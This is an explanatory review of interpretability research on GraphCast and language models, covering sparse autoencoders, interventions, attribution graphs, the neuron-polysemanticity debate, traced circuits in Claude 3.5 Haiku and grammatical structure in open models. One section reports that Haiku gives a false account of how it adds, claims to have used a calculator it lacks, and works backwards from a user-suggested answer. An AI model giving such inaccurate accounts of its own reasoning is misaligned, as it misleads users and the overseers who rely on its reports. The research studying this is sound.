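Even with both readings, the method relies on few features being active at once. If the first and second features are both active at 0.9, the vector is (0.45, 0.78), and each feature measures 0.45, half its true strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel and both neurons are at zero. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Interference is much milder in a real model, since a space of 512 dimensions contains a very large number of directions that are almost perpendicular.

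In the toy case we know the directions. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them from examples. MacMillan and Ouellette used a version with these two equations:

α = TopK(W_enc (v − b)),

v̂ = W_dec α + b.

The encoder subtracts a constant b from the vector v, then uses the matrix W_enc to compare the result with every direction in a large dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, which gives the list of feature strengths α. The decoder matrix W_dec multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to give v̂, a reconstruction of v. In the toy case, with k = 1 and b = 0, the encoder gives (−0.45, 0.90, −0.45), TopK turns this into (0, 0.90, 0), and the decoder returns (−0.45, 0.78).

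Training adjusts both matrices and the constant to reduce the difference between v and v̂. Because the autoencoder can use only k directions for any one vector, it reconstructs the vectors best with directions that recur across many of them. MacMillan and Ouellette fixed the length of every direction at one, so that the strength α alone measures how active a feature is.

The main autoencoder takes each vector of 512 numbers from GraphCast's eighth layer and rewrites it as a combination of at most 32 directions from a dictionary of 4,096. Each layer provides about 2.39 billion vectors, one for every mesh node at every six-hourly state over four decades. The limit of 32 was a compromise, since a higher limit reduces the reconstruction error but leaves more directions to interpret at each node.

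The autoencoder gives each feature a direction and a strength but doesn't name it. To name a feature in a language model, a researcher usually reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. For GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette mapped where and when each feature was active. They point out that naming features is harder for weather, because concepts in language already have descriptions in words, whereas specialists in fluid motion disagree about what counts as a coherent structure. Some define one by how it carries air along, others by how predictable it is.

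A good reconstruction shows that a short list of learned directions can describe the model's activation vectors, but not that the model computes with those directions. A different dictionary size or k would have produced a somewhat different list, and the evidence is still correlational, as with a probe.

### Interventions

Probes, lenses and autoencoders can all, in principle, pick out an internal value that accompanies an output without causing it, just as a falling barometer accompanies a storm. To test whether the value affects the output, researchers change it during a run and see whether the output changes.

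MacMillan and Ouellette did this with their cyclone feature. They first split each activation vector into the part that the autoencoder reproduces and the error it leaves:

v = v̂ + (v − v̂).

They then multiplied the strength of the chosen feature f by 1 + γ and left every other strength alone. A positive γ amplifies the feature, a negative γ weakens it, and γ = −1 removes it. After rebuilding the vector from the altered strengths, they added the error back and let the remaining layers run as usual. Almost everything cancels in this calculation, and the new vector is simply

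ṽ = v + γ αᶠ dᶠ,

where αᶠ is the feature's original strength and dᶠ its direction. In the toy case, γ = 0.5 raises the second feature from 0.9 to 1.35 and moves the vector from (−0.45, 0.78) to (−0.68, 1.17).

The researchers needed the error term to separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the autoencoder's copying error. Without it, the later layers would receive the autoencoder's imperfect copy v̂, and the forecast would change even with γ = 0.

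With the error restored, the two runs have the same weights and input and differ only in the change along one direction, so any difference between the forecasts must come from that change. A probe cannot support this conclusion, however high its F1 score, because the researcher only sees that two values vary together, and something else may cause both.

Multiplication can also strengthen or weaken a feature, such as one for cyclones, only where it is already active. To introduce a feature where it is inactive, researchers add a fixed amount of its direction. Lee (2024) describes an example in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*. Anthropic added a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to the vector at every word, and the resulting version of Claude brought up the bridge whatever the user asked.

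Interventions can also give ambiguous results. Changing a direction may alter the forecast for a reason that has little to do with the name researchers gave it. A large change can push the vector far outside its normal range, and the later layers may then respond erratically. A useful control is to make an equally large change in a random direction, which should have a smaller or less specific effect. A null result is ambiguous too, because a second mechanism may have done the removed feature's job.

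Intervening on one feature also leaves most of the mechanism unexplained, because it shows that the feature affects the output but not what activated it or which later features passed on its effect. MacMillan and Ouellette regard their experiment as a first step towards tracing, feature by feature, how GraphCast predicts a hurricane.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues trace such chains in language models with attribution graphs. The main obstacle is a small network in every transformer layer that processes the vector at each position separately. Its neurons combine their inputs non-linearly, so there is no simple way to measure how much a given feature going into the network contributed to a given feature coming out.

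Researchers get around this with a transcoder, which is a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives. A transcoder receives the vector x that enters the small network and learns to predict the vector y that comes out:

a = ReLU(E x + c), y ≈ D a + g.

The matrices E and D and the constants c and g are learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As with an autoencoder, training favours solutions in which only a few of the strengths in a are above zero. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* groups autoencoders and transcoders as ways to break activation vectors into features and circuits. A transcoder is better suited to circuits because each of its features represents a step in the computation. The feature responds to one direction in the input, a row of E, and adds another direction to the output, a column of D.

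To draw a graph, researchers put a transcoder in place of each small network and run the model on a single input. They record which features are active. They also record the proportions in which each position drew on earlier ones, and hold these fixed for the rest of the analysis. What remains between one feature and the next is only multiplication and addition. In the simplest case, where the source feature s and the target feature t are at the same position, the contribution of s to t is

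A(s→t) = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ),

where aₛ is the strength of the source, dₛ the direction it adds to the running total and eₜ the direction to which the target responds. The contributions to a feature, together with constants and error terms, add up exactly to its input. The researchers draw each contribution as an arrow, delete the weak ones and follow the remaining arrows back from the output.

For example, suppose a feature that promotes plural verbs receives 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 from a feature for plural subjects and 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.5 from a feature for singular nouns nearby. Its total input is 2.5, so it is active. According to the graph, removing the plural-subject feature would lower the total to −0.5, and ReLU would switch the verb feature off. Researchers can check this by intervening in the original model.

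This check is necessary because the graph describes a model in which transcoders replace parts of the original. A transcoder may produce the same output as the original network by a different route. Its errors appear in the graph as unexplained contributions, and if they are large, the graph explains little. Because the method fixes the proportions between positions, a graph can show that information from "keys" reached the verb, but not why the model drew on "keys" rather than "cabinet". Each graph also covers only one input. Attribution graphs offer the most ambitious explanation of the five methods, but until interventions confirm a graph, it is weaker evidence than a single well-controlled intervention.

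### Neurons or learned directions?

Autoencoders and transcoders are popular largely because researchers believe single neurons are poor units of analysis. Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, though many researchers took them as evidence of it. For example, two neurons could represent only two features, with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features, but there is no superposition because the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align each axis with one feature.

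The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways in which a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. The other two are that the model represents features non-linearly, or that it represents things by composition without separate features. The essay also quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda writes that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but not the reverse.

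*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 15 October 2026) argues that most neurons that look polysemantic do one job that researchers failed to recognise. It contrasts generalisation, in which a network groups similar things in a neuron, with superposition, in which it groups unrelated things because they seldom occur together. A list of what activates a neuron is a clue to what the neuron does if generalisation produced the grouping, but it reveals very little if superposition did, because the grouping is then close to arbitrary.

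Cammarata's main example is the neuron for cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. This description also fits the Hindustan Times's report that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

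Some neurons are hard to describe in a single way. Cammarata proposes that they develop through "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that branch off from earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call the mixture arbitrary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded to the letters "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them.

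An ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to the essay, unintentionally illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. Its explanation is that they are all manufactured in Italy. Such a description is useful only if it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs. The V shape can be tested this way, because anyone can show the network more pointed and rounded objects. In a language model, the test would have to be repeated for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

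The headline figures need similar care. Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old language model. The Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of the sample to have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that his 2023 project could interpret. A random sample of 500 would put the true share within about four percentage points of 70%, so sampling error is not the reason for caution.

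The two figures measure different things. In 2023 a neuron counted only if GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half the variation in its activity. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons met this standard. The newer figure comes from judging, with much better tools, whether a neuron has one main meaning. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to comparing 1.7% with the 90% that Cammarata reports for Qwen3-32B. Some of the increase must come from the change of standard, but the published figures do not show how much. Cammarata notes that the share also depends on how many of a neuron's weak responses one counts.

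An OpenAI employee predicted that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, but others were openly sceptical. *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage (2026) quotes several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

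Nanda also thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, IBTimes reported, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He told the Hindustan Times that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when active together with a neuron for socks, and no one could tell this from the two labels. In the toy case, too, the meaning of (−0.45, 0.78) comes from the two readings combined. Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is an open question.

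The cyclone probes do not test Cammarata's claim, although the best single entry of GraphCast's activation vectors scored 0.01 and the best learned feature scored 0.48. MacMillan and Ouellette call the entries neurons, but the entries belong to the running total to which every layer adds. Beylich and colleagues note that nothing ties the information in that total to any particular set of axes. Cammarata studies the neurons inside the small networks that compute what each layer adds. Each of those neurons applies its own non-linear function to its own input, which makes it a better candidate for a natural unit than an entry in the total. Nobody appears to have audited the neurons inside GraphCast's layers in the way he does.

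If single neurons are good units, researchers can build attribution graphs directly from them, without a transcoder or its reconstruction error. Otherwise, researchers still need learned dictionaries, despite the flaws of those dictionaries. The essay's claim is still a working hypothesis and has not been peer reviewed. Cammarata has promised a companion paper with the technical details of the work on language models.

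## What computations have been found inside language models?

Researchers have traced very few computations inside a large language model from input to output. The most detailed cases come from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. Even a trimmed graph can contain hundreds of features, so they grouped features with related meanings by hand. They named the groups before intervening on the original model, which made it harder to adjust their interpretation to match the results.

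### Two steps to a state capital

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might skip the first step if it memorised a similar sentence from its training text.

The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas group and the capital-naming group together activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". The shortcut is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

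Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the capital-naming features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

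They also replaced the middle step. They collected the features for California from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this mechanism.

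The swap shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary run, when the shortcut is active too.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A line of rhyming verse has to make sense and end on the right sound. Since a language model produces one fragment at a time, it could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and look for a suitable word only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this.

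When Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" led to the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line, and also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle.

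Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". To test the timing, the researchers suppressed the features for both words at each position in turn and added a feature for "green" found in another poem. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break.

Researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "fall", for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green." The sentence is grammatical and suits the rainy scene, but it doesn't rhyme, evidently because the added feature outweighed the need to rhyme.

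Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, in the sense that the model represents a future word and this representation affects the words before it. They found features representing a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, their tools may have missed these features, or the model may have improvised.

### Adding by two routes at once

Haiku's method for adding two-digit numbers is less like anything taught at school. For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths:

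approximate: about 36 + about 60 → about 92,

exact last digit: ends in 6 + ends in 9 → ends in 5.

The model needs both paths to get the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the approximate path only has to come within five of the true sum. The nearest one to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The exact path uses what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features, each of which responds to a particular pair of last digits. The model only has to memorise a small table, since there are just 100 ordered pairs of digits.

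To identify what each feature did, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's strength on a grid of the two numbers. A feature for an approximate sum appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same total, such as 30 + 62 and 50 + 42, lie on the same diagonal. A lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 appears as regularly spaced points.

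The same lookup feature is active in text that contains no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication, 1995. That year is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so the calculation again adds a 9 and a 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in addition generally, though Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

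When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same approximate and exact paths as before, and no sign of carrying. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever weights reduced its errors. The explanation therefore need not match the method, and a false explanation does not imply any intention to mislead.

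A model's account of its own work can also be accurate. When Haiku computed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the graph. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it has no apparent way to calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. In another version, the user suggested an answer, and Haiku worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it. Someone reading only the written reasoning could not reliably distinguish these cases.

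### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. One reason for the low rate is that the graphs describe a replacement model, in which learned features replace the neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested such a replacement for a small 18-layer model. Its most likely next fragment matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The match may be better on ordinary text, because the test excluded easy prompts, where the original gave its top prediction a probability of at least 80%.

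For each graph, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly, but only on that graph's input. Trimming a graph typically removes about 90% of its features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

Interventions on the original model provide a partial check on the graph, but some are less independent of it than they appear. To alter a feature that acts across several layers, the researchers hold those layers at the altered values, so any effect within them necessarily agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's output, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the most important evidence.

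The largest gap concerns attention, the process by which each position draws on earlier ones. The original graphs take as given how much each position draws on each earlier one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model drew on that word rather than another.

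Their solution uses the score that determines how strongly one position draws on another. Leaving out constants and error terms, they write it as a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ),

where aᵢ and uᵢ are the strengths and directions of the features at the later position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those at the earlier one, and W is a matrix of the model's own weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the two positions together. For the second "Aunt", some terms came from a search for any name and others from a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" in this calculation, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

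They had to make the change in about 3 to 10% of the model's attention heads, the units that each compute their own proportions. They suspect that when one head stops drawing on "Sally", a later one compensates. If so, an experimenter who switched off only one head could easily conclude that it did nothing.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The features in the state-capital and rhyme cases stand for separate things, such as Texas or "rabbit", but other computations involve a quantity that varies smoothly. A language model that continues text with a fixed line width has to place line breaks correctly, although its input is only a sequence of text fragments and doesn't show the page layout. Suppose the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 44 characters and the next word has 8. The word will not fit, so the model should predict a line break.

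In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Haiku does this by adding up the lengths of the fragments and representing the total as a position on a curve in the space of activation vectors. Attention heads then "twist" this curve, which helps the model estimate how much room is left.

A curve has an advantage over a straight line here. If the model represented the count c as c times a fixed direction d, then any weighted sum of the vector's entries would have the form

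w · (c d) = c (w · d),

which can only rise or fall steadily as c increases. No such sum could be largest at 44. On a circle, by contrast, a count corresponds to an angle θ and the vector is (cos θ, sin θ). Comparing it with the direction at angle φ gives

cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ),

which is largest when θ = φ. A later layer can therefore pick out counts near any chosen value. The curve in Haiku is more complicated than a circle, but the same principle applies.

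Gurnee and colleagues broke these vectors into sparse features and found a family of features that each cover part of the curve. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. Someone who looked only at the list of features would see many seemingly unrelated detectors for different line lengths and might miss that they all belong to one variable. Most of this field's evidence consists of such lists, which can hide a simple structure as well as reveal one.

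### A workspace inside the model?

In the state-capital case, "Texas" affects the answer but doesn't appear in it. The same is true of Haiku's rough sum of 92, but the model's explanation of how it added is false. Do language models keep some of their internal contents in a form they can report and reuse, and process the rest automatically?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's activity is automatic, but a small part becomes available to many processes at once, so that a person can describe it and reason with it deliberately.

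To look for something similar, the Anthropic team developed the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how internal activity affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "Texas" by 0.6 in one context, 0.3 in a second and nothing in a third. The average is 0.3, so the direction tends to make the model say "Texas", even if the model doesn't say it in a particular context. The Jacobian lens therefore measures what the model is disposed to say, unlike the lenses of the previous section, which show what it would predict now.

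The team uses the name "J-space" for the contents that the lens picks out. They report that the model can describe these contents, bring them up and hold them on request, use them for intermediate steps in silent reasoning, and pass them to a wide range of later computations. Other processing continues without them.

Some of these properties are more informative than others. The model's ability to put the selected contents into words is expected, since the lens selects whatever tends to make the model produce particular words. The other properties depend less on how the team defined the J-space, particularly the finding that many different computations can use the same contents. An averaging method like this one will also miss a representation that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it equally in others.

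Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux and so have a stake in it. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), places the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, and the exchange led to some of the changes. Their commentary is therefore closer to peer review than to an independent test.

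Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model whose weights are public. It interprets the study as leaving open whether Claude has subjective experiences. Any further conclusion depends mostly on one's theory of consciousness. Evidence of a workspace matters a great deal to someone who thinks that being conscious of information is just sharing it in this way, but far less to someone who thinks consciousness also requires a living body.

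The workspace idea might explain why Haiku misdescribes its own addition. If the lookup features lie outside the J-space, the model couldn't access them when explaining how it adds and would have to rely on textbook descriptions instead. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by applying the lens to the addition prompts.

### Is there one store of knowledge?

In a banana experiment that MIT Technology Review described in January 2026, Claude used different mechanisms to supply the colour of bananas and to judge the sentence "Bananas are yellow". This is evidence against the idea that a language model works like a database, with a single entry that it uses for every answer about the colour of bananas, so that changing the entry would change all the answers together.

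Further training might then change one mechanism but not the other, so that a model calls bananas yellow but rejects the sentence. This contradiction would not show that the model was lying, since there may be no single belief behind its answers. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* goes further and claims that the two mechanisms are not connected. The magazine's article doesn't say this, and different mechanisms can share parts.

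Kamath and colleagues found a related separation when they studied how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku chose option B, 1945. It had features for the year and a separate feature that marked the option as a correct answer, and attention heads used this mark to find the letter "B". The researchers tested the mechanism by suppressing the mark on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. Such a model could represent the right date and still choose the wrong letter if the mark were on the wrong option.

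But the model also uses some of its knowledge across many tasks. The lookup feature for 6 and 9, for example, works in sums, in journal citations and in tables of astronomical measurements. Other knowledge is specific to a task, and researchers have to find out case by case which knowledge is shared. One question is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned a fact, and it is safer to ask in several forms.

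### Do the same mechanisms appear in other models?

Nearly all of these findings come from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. The best independent check so far concerns state capitals. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They found small sets of neurons that encode particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by altering these neurons. Because they traced the model's own neurons rather than learned features, their result also weakens the suspicion that the two-step route in Haiku was a product of such features.

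Arora and colleagues also measured how much of a computation their circuits capture, using the base version of the same model and sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They took m, the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

Here m_full is measured on the whole model, m_circuit with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value, and m_none with the whole model fixed at its average values. If the three values were 5.0, 4.8 and 0, faithfulness would be 0.96. The reverse test fixes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model free, which should give a value near zero if the circuit contains everything that matters. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to the ideal on both tests, averaged over four sentence patterns. But the sentences were short and built from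 templates, and a circuit for freely written text may be much larger.

The evidence from other models on line breaks is mixed. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks in artificial text. A curve representing the character count formed fairly abruptly, at about the time the predictions became accurate. Removing the count from the activation vectors made a difference only once the curve had formed. So the task itself seems to favour this solution, at least in a model that has nothing else to learn.

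General-purpose models differ more. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same counting in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with 410 million to 9 billion weights. They found that a model's size does not by itself determine how well it places line breaks, so researchers can't assume that a larger model contains a mechanism because a smaller one does. They also compared the features they found with automatically written descriptions, some of which were misleading. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which repeats part of the original study on Llama 3.1-8B, reports a result that conflicts with Anthropic's.

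## What have language models learned about grammar, and what does it tell linguists?

Grammar is a good subject for comparing a language model with its target system. Linguists have described sentence structure in detail for decades, so researchers know what to look for, and much of the work uses open models that anyone can examine. The models contain a good deal of grammatical structure, but linguists disagree sharply about what this means for the study of human language.

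### A parse tree among the vectors

In "Keys to cabinets rust", the subject of "rust" is "keys", although "cabinets" is right next to the verb. Linguists represent such relations with parse trees. In a common kind, the dependency tree, every word except the main verb depends on exactly one other word. Here "keys" depends on "rust", "cabinets" depends on "keys" and, under one convention, "to" depends on "cabinets". *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of steps between them in the tree. "Keys" and "rust" are one step apart, and "cabinets" and "rust" are two.

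In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning devised the structural probe to find out whether activation vectors reflect these distances. The probe is a single matrix B, and an automatic procedure fits it to sentences that already have parse trees. As Chi, Hewitt and Manning explain in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), the squared distance between words i and j is

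d(i, j) = ‖B hᵢ − B hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for the two words and the double bars stand for length. The procedure adjusts B until d(i, j) is as close as possible to the number of steps in the tree, for every pair of words in every sentence.

Suppose B turns the vectors for the four words into

rust = (0, 0, 0), keys = (1, 0, 0), cabinets = (1, 1, 0), to = (1, 1, 1).

The squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in their lists. It is 1 for "rust" and "keys", 2 for "rust" and "cabinets" and 3 for "rust" and "to". The other three pairs also match the tree. This works because each step in the tree is perpendicular to the others, so the squares of the steps add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Plain distances would fail for some trees. If three words depend on the same verb, each should be one unit from the verb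 and two units from the other two words, but only two points can meet this condition, on opposite sides of the verb.

Real vectors fit a tree only approximately. To recover a tree from them, a program starts with a single word and repeatedly attaches the remaining word closest to a word already in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, but not for simple baselines. Because the same matrix has to work for every sentence, the result suggests that BERT arranges words by their grammatical relations in a consistent way. But a distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two words depends on the other. It also can't show whether a noun is the verb's subject or its object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) set out to remove both limitations. Researchers also need control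 tasks to check that the probe hasn't learned the structure by itself, and even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the tree.

### Moving a gap from one construction to another

Testing whether a model uses a grammatical structure requires an intervention. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) reports such a test on sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. "Who" is called the filler, and the empty place after "liked" is called the gap. "I know that the man liked him" has no gap. A model that handles the difference should predict a full stop after "liked" in the first sentence and an object such as "him" in the second.

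Relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") have gaps too. Most linguistic theories treat these constructions as different on the surface but alike underneath. A language model might instead learn each one separately.

Boguraev and colleagues studied seven constructions: three types of question, relative clauses, clefts, pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was...") and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked"). They generated pairs of sentences from templates and ran them through Pythia, a family of open models, in versions with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. At one layer and one word, they replaced the vector b from the sentence without a gap by

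b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a,

where s is the matching vector from the sentence with a gap and a is a direction of length one. The formula gives b the same amount of a as s has and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. For example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 0) and s = (0, 2). Then b · a = 0.6 and s · a = 1.6, so b moves one unit along a and becomes (1.6, 0.8).

Nobody knows the right direction, a, in advance, so an automatic procedure searches for the one that makes the model continue the altered sentence as if it had a gap. The model's weights stay fixed during the search. Boguraev and colleagues searched with six constructions and tested the resulting direction on the seventh, because success on the constructions used in the search would show little.

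They also tested the learned directions on two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which links words at a similar distance but involves no gap. The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, which calls for the same predictions (a full stop or "him") for a different reason. In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on the held-out constructions than on either control, at every position tested. The larger models gave similar results. This is good evidence that Pythia handles different gaps with partly shared mechanisms, as most linguists would have expected.

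Other results fit textbook accounts less well. The transfer was stronger when both sentences had an animate filler ("who") or both had an inanimate one ("what"), even within a single construction. Animacy has no such role in the usual account of English gaps. Mechanisms also tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones, which suggests that the training data contains too few examples of the rare ones for the model to develop separate mechanisms for them.

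Relative clauses were an exception, passing little on to the other constructions although they were the most frequent. Topicalisation was also an exception because it was rare but received little from the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to these constructions being unlike the rest. That is plausible, but seven constructions are too few to test it well.

Directions learned from one-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences. They had an effect on the opening words, which look the same in both kinds of sentence, but lost it at the first verb and regained it towards the second. All the sentences were in English and came from templates, so nobody yet knows how the mechanism behaves in ordinary writing or in languages that form questions differently.

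### One plural for many languages

If a model has an abstract concept of "plural", it might use the same one for English, Turkish and Hebrew. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that languages share in this way. They studied two models with eight billion weights each: Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages.

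The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model. They also trained a separate probe for each combination of language and grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, and picked out the 32 features that most influenced each probe. To compare two languages, they divided the number of features their sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one set. For instance, if two probes have 21 features in common, the overlap is 21 / (32 + 32 − 21), or about 49%. The overlaps reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

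Removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the Llama probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small group of features. Because these results only show what the probes relied on, Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the model itself. They had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed present tense to past or singular to plural, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties.

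For some properties, however, one feature was not enough, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that features with a strong effect on a probe did not always have a similar effect on the translation. Because the autoencoder learned mostly from English text, the shared features may be closer to English categories than to those of other languages. The evidence supports shared grammatical features in these models, but these need not correspond to universals of human language, since limited capacity could lead a model to reuse features even if the human brain does not.

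### Do the models refute Chomsky?

Noam Chomsky has long argued that children learn their first language so quickly because they are born with a universal grammar, which limits the forms a human language can take. Steven Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) argues that language models undermine this view. They start without any grammar and learn from text alone to handle constructions that linguists thought no one could master without innate help, which shows that a general learning procedure can learn them. Piantadosi also proposes the models themselves as theories of language.

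Chomsky's best reply is that the models can learn too many kinds of language. A theory of language should explain why human languages have some forms and never others. In a 2023 newspaper article with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, the programs' success with English doesn't help explain why English is the kind of language people can learn.

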